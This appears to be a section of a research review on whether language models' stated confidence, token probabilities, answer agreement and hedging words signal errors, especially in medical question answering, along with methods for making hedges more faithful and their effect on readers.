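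Language may also affect how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option and found an AUROC of 0.74 for a Qwen model in English but 0.65 in Arabic. Jais, a model built for both languages, scored 0.62 in English and 0.60 in Arabic. The Arabic and English questions were not translations of each other, so the difference could come from the questions. Bentegeac and colleagues found AUROCs of only 0.56 and 0.59 for two small models on exam questions from mainland China.

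### Removing the right answer

Researchers can also make errors more likely and see whether confidence falls. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) did this with 500 medical exam questions and five models. They added warnings to the questions in one experiment and removed the correct option in the other. They describe the study as a test of missing clinical information, but they didn't delete any facts about patients.

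The warnings ranged from a note that some details might be incomplete to advice to answer cautiously because the information might be insufficient. The strongest warning lowered average confidence by only 1 to 4 points. There was little reason for confidence to fall, since the questions were as complete as before and accuracy barely changed, but Tahermazandarani and colleagues see the small drop as a failure to register uncertainty.

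The second experiment is closer to a controlled test of whether reported confidence tracks errors. It replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted only that choice as right.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, right option removed | Confidence, original | Confidence, right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 80.9% | 69.1% |
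| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 38.2% | 90.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 36.8% | 90.1% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 15.6% | 90.8% | 97.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 23.8% | 98.7% | 99.8% |

The subject and the text of each question stayed the same, so topic can't explain the result. If confidence followed error, it should have dropped about as far as accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 64 points and its confidence by 12, while Llama and Mistral became more confident. GPT-5 still had the lowest share of answers that were both wrong and at or above 80% confidence, at 18.6% compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o.

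The wording of the new option may have made the models look worse than they were. The question still contained all the necessary information, and only the answer was missing from the list. A model able to answer the original question could reasonably have chosen the nearest alternative over "insufficient information", although its confidence should still have fallen. The experiment also compares averages, so it doesn't show whether a model reported lower confidence in its wrong choices than in its right ones on the altered questions.

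Afrasyab used a more accurate replacement, "None of the other answers is correct", and told the models that such an option might apply. On 100 US licensing questions, four newer models still picked a wrong option 6% to 18% of the time. On 200 questions from the same collection that Tahermazandarani and colleagues used, they did so 25% to 41% of the time, well below the 62% to 81% in the older study. The models, the wording and the hint all differed, so it's unclear which change helped most.

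*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* reports that models' confidence fell when clinical facts were missing and rose with the strength of the evidence for a diagnosis. Models may lower their confidence more readily when a case lacks facts than when none of the listed options is right.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues also measured token probability after removing the right option. Llama's averaged 28%, barely above the 25% that four equally likely options would get, while its stated confidence was 97%. If the measurement is sound, Llama was almost undecided, and its stated confidence did not reflect this at all. GPT-4o's token probability averaged 88%, even though most of its answers were wrong. Putting that probability into words would produce confident text. The study gives no token probabilities for the original questions, so it can't show whether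 either model's average fell when the right option was removed.

### From multiple choice to free text

Patients don't usually give a model four answers to choose from. A list gives the model specific answers to compare, and a single-letter reply makes token probability and agreement between replies easy to measure. With free-text answers, someone has to decide which words state the medical claim and whether two differently worded replies mean the same thing.

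In *Large Language Model Uncertainty Measurement and Calibration for Medical Diagnosis and Treatment*, Savage, Wang and colleagues tested four older models on questions without answer options, and doctors marked the answers. They sampled 15 replies per question and measured agreement among them in two ways. One method used GPT-4 to count the replies that matched the most common answer, and the other turned each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists.

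| Model | Best agreement AUROC, diagnosis | Best agreement AUROC, treatment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Agreement usually worked better than both stated confidence and token probability, so a hidden signal can remain even when questions have no answer options. But stated confidence was best for Llama 3 on diagnosis, and token probability was best for Llama 2 on treatment.

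The signals generally worked better for diagnosis than for treatment, but this may be partly because the diagnosis results pooled hard and easier questions. The diagnosis questions included 200 difficult case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, on which GPT-4 averaged 32%, and exam-style questions, on which it averaged more than 60%. The treatment questions included no such case reports. A signal that only distinguished the case reports from the exam questions would therefore score well on diagnosis without being any use on treatment.

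Agreement between repeated answers also fails as a measure of confidence when a model repeats the same mistake. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* gives the example of a patient whose only known symptom is a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, so repeated answers ought to vary. If flu dominates the training data, a model may answer flu nearly every time, and its consistency then reflects how common flu is in the data rather than how strong the evidence is. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, even the best models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, repeated their answers far more often than they were right.

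Token probabilities are also not always available. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because the developers didn't provide them at the time, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues couldn't get them for GPT-5. A hospital could instead ask a model the same question 15 times and compare the answers, at 15 times the cost, but a patient who asks once about ibuprofen has only the wording of the reply. These signals help that patient only if developers make the wording reflect them, for example by training models to hedge when their answers to a repeated question disagree.

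## When hedges do separate right from wrong answers

The strongest evidence that hedges can signal errors comes from the reasoning that many models write before they answer. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) built a score from the hedges in this reasoning, with an average AUROC of 0.75. Hedges in the answers themselves had an AUROC of 0.50 on the MRI questions and 0.56 in the pre-registered study of five models.

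### Hedges and checks in the reasoning

The score compares the words a model uses when it is unsure with the words it uses when it checks its work. For a piece of reasoning *T*, the hedge-to-verify ratio is

HVR(*T*) = *h*(*T*) / (*v*(*T*) + 1),

where *h*(*T*) is the number of hedges, such as "maybe" and "possibly", and *v*(*T*) is the number of checking phrases, such as "recheck" and "verifying". A higher ratio suggests that the answer is more likely to be wrong.

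Suppose a model hedges three times while calculating a drip rate. If it never checks the result, the ratio is 3/1 = 3. If it checks twice, the ratio is 3/3 = 1. Checks lower the ratio because they may have settled the doubt. With no hedges, the ratio is 0 however often the model checks. The ratio depends only on word counts, so a careless "let me check" lowers it as much as a careful one.

Each tested model has its own word lists. To build them, Pandey and colleagues asked four models for words that express doubt or checking and kept those that most of them suggested. A program then searched 90 samples of each tested model's reasoning for phrases with similar meanings. The search did not require knowing which answers were right. Using only the starting words lowered the ratio's AUROC for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one benchmark from 0.83 to 0.70.

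The study tested seven models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BBH (varied reasoning tasks), and MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions from many subjects). The table gives averages over the 21 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Signal | Answers needed per question | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 1 | 0.751 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.745 |
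| Length of the reasoning | 1 | 0.696 |
| Agreement between answers | 10 | 0.741 |
| Ratio combined with stated confidence | 1 | 0.790 |

Pandey and colleagues calculated each AUROC within one model and one benchmark, which rules out differences between models as an explanation for these results. Part of the effect could still come from differences between subjects. The ratio's AUROC averaged 0.79 on MMLU-Pro, which covers subjects from law to physics, and 0.74 on GPQA-Diamond, which covers only science. But 0.74 is far above what the other studies found for hedges in answers.

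### Reasoning with no hedges

About a quarter of the 5,455 answers had no hedges in their reasoning, and 96.1% of those were right. About 80% of all the answers were right, so the figure for answers with at least one hedge in their reasoning was about 75%.

By these figures, about 95% of wrong answers and 70% of right ones had a hedge in their reasoning. A hedge in the reasoning is therefore only weak evidence that the answer is wrong, but the absence of one is a good sign that it is right. In the final answers that Sadi and colleagues studied, the absence of a hedge was a much weaker sign of a right answer, because three-quarters of the wrong answers had none.

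| Model | Answers with no hedge in the reasoning | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 98.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.9% | 94.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 30.2% | 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.7% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 9.7% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9% | 57.1% (4 of 7) |

Claude and Grok gave 60% of the answers with no hedge, so part of the gap between 96% and 75% may be due to differences between models. The rule is also not very useful for Gemini and the smallest Qwen model, whose reasoning nearly always contained a hedge.

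One annotator re-examined the 54 answers that had no hedge in the reasoning but were marked wrong. Only eight were clear mistakes by the model. Thirty came from faulty grading or answer keys, and 16 from ambiguous questions. Counting only the eight clear mistakes as errors would raise the accuracy of answers without hedges from 96.1% to 99.4%. But the audit didn't cover the answers with hedges, and some of their apparent errors are probably grading mistakes too, so the 99.4% can't fairly be compared with the 75% for answers with hedges.

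### Why the reasoning may reveal more than the answer

A model has usually settled on an answer by the time it writes its final response, but its reasoning can still contain the alternatives it considered and unresolved doubts. Training may widen this difference in expressed uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues found that reward models give lower scores to hedged statements, and developers may not judge the reasoning by the same standard as the answer.

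The two measures can be roughly compared on GPT-OSS 120B. The hedge-to-verify ratio had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.81, while Tao, Yeh and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.68 for hedges in the model's answers to three sets of factual questions. The questions differed, so where the hedges appeared may not explain the whole gap. Pandey and colleagues also cite Podolak and Verma (2025), who found that reasoning brings out signs of confidence that are missing when a model answers directly.

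Looking in the reasoning isn't always enough, though. In the small rare-disease models, self-corrections in the reasoning were only a weak sign of error. *SELFDOUBT* also prompted the models for a confidence percentage at the end, which may have led them to assess their uncertainty more carefully than they would in an ordinary chat.

Someone who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen may see only a summary of its reasoning, or none. Pandey and colleagues had only summaries for Claude, Grok and Gemini. The ratio's average AUROC was 0.73 for these models and 0.77 for the models whose full reasoning they could read. A developer could count the hedges and show a warning when the ratio is high. But the study used only multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show how well such a warning would work for a patient's open question.

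### Hedges chosen by a trained program

Hedges in final answers can also be informative if something other than the model chooses them. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) presents a system for cases where retrieved information contradicts what a model learned in training. In one example, the retrieved information wrongly named Vladimir Lenin as the author of *The Double Helix*. The system reported that the information named Lenin, but added that, as far as it knew, the author was James Watson.

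The model first writes short notes about what it knows, in six separate runs. A small trained program then estimates how likely each note is to be true, partly from how many runs produced it. The program learned from notes that Pham and Tran had checked against Wikidata and the known answers, so its target is correctness. It turns the estimate *p* into a "spoken confidence":

*c* = *pU* / (*pU* + 1 − *p*),

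where *U* is 2 for a note that would help answer the question and 0.25 for a side fact. The system attaches "I am confident" to notes with *c* of at least 0.8, "I believe" from 0.5 up to 0.8, and "I am not sure, but possibly" below 0.5. Finally, the model reads the notes and the retrieved facts and writes the answer, with instructions to match the notes' hedges.

These hedges depend on how relevant a statement is as well as how likely it is to be true. A useful note gets "I am confident" if it has a two-thirds chance of being true, while a side fact needs a 94% chance. Even so, the hedges were a fair guide to whether the model's statement of what it knew was right.

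| Wording in the answer | Qwen3.5: answers | Qwen3.5: right | Llama 3.1 8B: answers | Llama 3.1 8B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| No such wording | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

The drop from 79.9% to 28.3% is large, but Qwen used none of these phrases in 67% of its answers. The two weaker kinds of phrase appeared in only 14% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.55, about the same as for unprompted hedges. Counting "I am confident" as a sign of correctness raises the AUROC to 0.62. Llama more often followed the instruction to hedge, and its AUROC is 0.60 without counting "I am confident" and 0.63 with it.

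The program did much better, separating Qwen's true notes from its false ones with an AUROC of about 0.83. A note isn't the same thing as an answer, but the difference suggests that the wording didn't reflect much of that information, and that a model told how confident to sound may not do so.

The program also can't detect a mistake that the model makes consistently. In all six runs, a model gave the biologist Richard Dawkins's doctoral adviser as John Maynard Smith, when it was Niko Tinbergen. Both the repetition and the model's check of its own note indicated high confidence.

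The hedge results come from general questions built from Wikidata, each paired with four versions of the facts. The program performed worse when Pham and Tran trained it on Qwen's notes and applied it to Llama's, with an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.69, but retraining restored its performance.

The wider system did poorly on law and medicine. On questions about housing law, Qwen was wrong about 60% of the time when it relied on its own knowledge, and the system scored below a simpler method that just read the retrieved text. On drug doses, Pham and Tran found no setting that kept the error rate low. They don't claim that the system is reliable enough for medical or legal decisions.

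### Wording compared with numbers and token probability

Tao and colleagues also found evidence that requested hedges can be useful. They compared three confidence signals from 80 models on MMLU-Pro: the hedging in the answer, a stated confidence score, and average token probability. On average, hedging was about 10% better than the next best signal in both AUROC and calibration error.

The comparison is probably biased in favor of hedges. The prompt asked for a number as well as hedging, so working out the number may have influenced the wording. Tao and colleagues also averaged token probability over the whole answer, which can make it a weaker signal. Finally, they relied on a judge model that may rate false statements as less certain.

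The AUROC for hedging was on average more than 10% higher in maths, biology, health and physics than in law, philosophy, history and psychology. Each AUROC compares right and wrong answers within one subject, so the higher figure for health can't come from extra hedging on medical questions. The difference between subjects could still arise if the judge spots errors more easily in some of them.

Tao and colleagues also found that the final stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and suit people's preferences, improved all three signals in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that reward models penalise hedges. Both could be true if training makes models better at expressing doubt when asked but less likely to do so unprompted.

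### Rewriting answers to match past accuracy

Two methods from 2026 try to make hedges more informative. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the model as it is and rewrite its answers. In the version that worked best, the steps are:

1. Ask the model the same question 20 times, group the answers by meaning and take one from the largest group.
2. Use that group's share of the 20 answers as the initial confidence.
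3. Adjust this confidence using questions whose correct answers are known.
4. Find the five hedging phrases closest to the adjusted confidence, in a list that judge models have rated for strength.
5. Have another model rewrite the answer using those phrases.

The third step makes correctness the target. If μ is the initial confidence, the adjusted confidence is

μ′ = σ(*w* · logit(μ) + *b*),

where logit(μ) is the logarithm of μ/(1 − μ), and σ turns the result back into a probability. The researchers fit *w* and *b* to answers marked right or wrong. With *w* = 1 and *b* = −1, for example, a confidence of 90% becomes 77%, and "almost certainly" might become "probably".

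The method was tested with five open-weight models on a reading comprehension dataset, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU. It cut the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59% on new questions from the dataset used for the adjustment, and by 30% to 62% when the adjustment was applied to a different dataset. The adjustment therefore works on unfamiliar questions, but these results don't show how well it works on medicine alone, because MMLU mixes medical questions with many other subjects.

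The adjustment can lower calibration error without making the hedges better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If *w* is positive, it never changes how the answers rank by confidence, so the AUROC of the confidence scores stays the same. Improving discrimination would require replacing the model's original wording with a better signal, such as agreement between its answers.

Looking up phrases in a list seems to help the rewriting model choose hedges that match the adjusted confidence. When Yeh and colleagues gave the model the adjusted confidence without the list, its hedges matched less closely. But the same three judge models rated both the phrases on the list and the finished answers. The researchers checked these judges against human ratings, but patients may still read the rewritten answers differently.

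### Training a model to report its own confidence

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) instead train the model to report how confident it is. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. "Metacognitive" refers to judging one's own performance.

During training, the model writes several answers to each question and puts a confidence score after every sentence. The researchers estimate the model's internal confidence in a sentence from how consistently the other sampled answers support that sentence. The model is rewarded mainly for scores that match this estimate. Smaller parts of the reward cover correctness, how well the scores match correctness, and format.

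The model also has to predict what share of its confidence scores will match. If *F* is the actual share and *P* is the prediction, the accuracy of the prediction is

*Z* = 1 − (*P* − *F*)².

When an answer's confidence scores match better than average, training multiplies that part of the learning signal by 1 + *Z*. Suppose the model predicted that *F* would be 0.5, but four of its five scores match, so *F* is 0.8. Then *Z* is 0.91 and the multiplier is 1.91. With a perfect prediction, the multiplier would be 2. After training, another model turns the scores into hedges suited to the reader and the task.

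The extra feedback improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning without reducing the accuracy of the answers. The researchers trained on a single dataset, but the skill carried over to unfamiliar topics when they tested it on ten tasks from at least six subject areas. Human evaluators rated the finished hedges above those of the strongest competing method 96% of the time on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness.

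The method mainly trains the model's hedges to match its own confidence, so it can succeed and still leave a dangerous error unhedged if the model makes that error consistently. The smaller reward for calibration against correctness may help, but it can't identify which of the model's firm beliefs are false.

Faithful hedges could still be a big improvement on ordinary ones. In the tests by Savage and colleagues, agreement between a model's repeated answers was usually a fairly good guide to its errors on medical questions. Wording that reflected this agreement exactly would be an equally good guide, and a model trained to hedge this way could do so without answering the same question 20 times.

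### What well-placed and misplaced hedges do to readers

An accurate hedge helps only if people act on it. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, people who saw only the AI's usual message accepted 78% of its wrong moves and couldn't tell them from right ones. Combining precise descriptions with hedges on known errors cut the share of wrong moves accepted to 36%. With both, people who couldn't see the board detected errors about as well as people who could.

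If each rejected move counts as a warning, the formula for a yes/no signal gives an AUROC for people's decisions. It was 0.61 with the description alone, 0.69 with hedges on known errors, and 0.55 when the model's own uncertainty determined the hedges. People therefore decided less well with hedges based on the model's uncertainty than with no hedges. Misplaced hedges could also make unhedged errors look safer, because people may learn to treat plain wording as a sign that the model is sure.

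It may be possible to target hedges better. The uncertainty score used for those hedges was weak, but similar scores had AUROCs of up to 0.66 elsewhere in the study. The participants were also judging recorded moves in a puzzle, so their choices had no consequences.

In medicine, even poorly targeted hedges might be worthwhile for some questions. If a quarter of a chatbot's answers are wrong and its hedges affect patients as the model's own hedges affected people in the experiment, patients will question about eight extra correct answers for every extra error they question. That could be worthwhile if the errors are dangerous drug combinations and patients can check with a quick call to a pharmacist, but not if each check means a trip to the emergency department.
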